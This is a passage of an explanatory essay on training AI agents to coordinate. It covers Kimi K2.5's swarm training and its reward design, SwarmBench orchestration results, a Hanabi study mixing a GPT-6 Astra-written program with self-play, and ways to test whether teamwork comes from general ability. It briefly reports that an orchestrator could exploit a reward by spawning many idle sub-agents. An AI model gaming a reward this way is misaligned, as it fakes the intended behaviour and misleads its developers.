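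The training had to overcome what the developers call "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator goes back to doing everything itself. They added a reward for creating sub-agents, but an orchestrator could exploit it by creating many with nothing useful to do, so they added another for sub-tasks that the sub-agents finished:

reward = *r*(result) + λ₁·*r*(sub-agents created) + λ₂·*r*(sub-tasks finished).

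The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so by the end only the result counted. The tutoring researchers thought scaffolding should fade as this help did.

The developers also limited the time a team could take, counting only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator spends one step handing out work and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31. Dividing the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 lowers the count to 19. The training tasks were hard to finish one step at a time, but their prompts didn't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

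The swarm scored 79.0% for accuracy and completeness on searches that required many separate pieces of information, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. Several agents can also search more in total than one can, so the training may not account for the whole gain. The successor, Kimi K2.6, uses the same method with up to 300 sub-agents.

Serial collapse is good evidence against expecting teamwork from general training alone. A capable model with the tools to delegate and a reward for good results could still settle into working alone. Working alone may even be sensible on many tasks, since a lone agent often beat a pair in CooperBench.

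A model can learn to use more helpers without learning to use them well. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time by doing so than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Orchestrating also leaves out much of what makes collaboration difficult, because the sub-agents take the orchestrator's assignments and it doesn't have to reach agreement with an equal.

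Chirra and colleagues combined general ability with specific training in Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program based on the human players' conventions. The researchers then trained a neural network through self-play, rewarding it for choosing the same moves as the program. The table gives average scores with two kinds of partner.

| Player | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots trained on human games |
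|---|---|---|
| Network trained by self-play alone | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Network trained with the program as a guide | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The combination did better than either of its parts, and it did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself. The bots trained on human games are a better test of play with unfamiliar partners, because the conventions describe how the Will-Hanabi bot plays. The best earlier method scored 19.7 with the human-trained bots. Self-play harmed play with unfamiliar partners when it was the only training, but it helped once something else had determined which conventions to learn.

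### What "by default" means for a trained model

Kimi describes its swarm as working "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". Kimi K2.5 divides up work by default in the sense that it needs no guidance beyond the goal, which matters to a customer deciding how much to write in a prompt. But it was trained to collaborate, so its behavior doesn't show whether teamwork emerges from general ability.

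Outsiders often can't check whether a model was trained to coordinate. Zhang examined public material up to May 2026 and found Kimi to be the clearest example of a model whose developer says it trained for coordination. Material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes agents working in parallel, including 16 copies of Claude that together built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, but doesn't disclose whether either company trained its models for this.

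Chirra and colleagues attribute the newest models' success with unfamiliar partners to an increase in general capability. The strongest models did do best, but the results would look the same if developers had also begun to train their newest models for teamwork. A developer could separate the two explanations by saving a copy of a model just before its multi-agent training and testing both versions with partners from other companies. If the earlier version already worked well with them, the skill came with general ability, whereas if only the later version did, the skill came from the multi-agent training.
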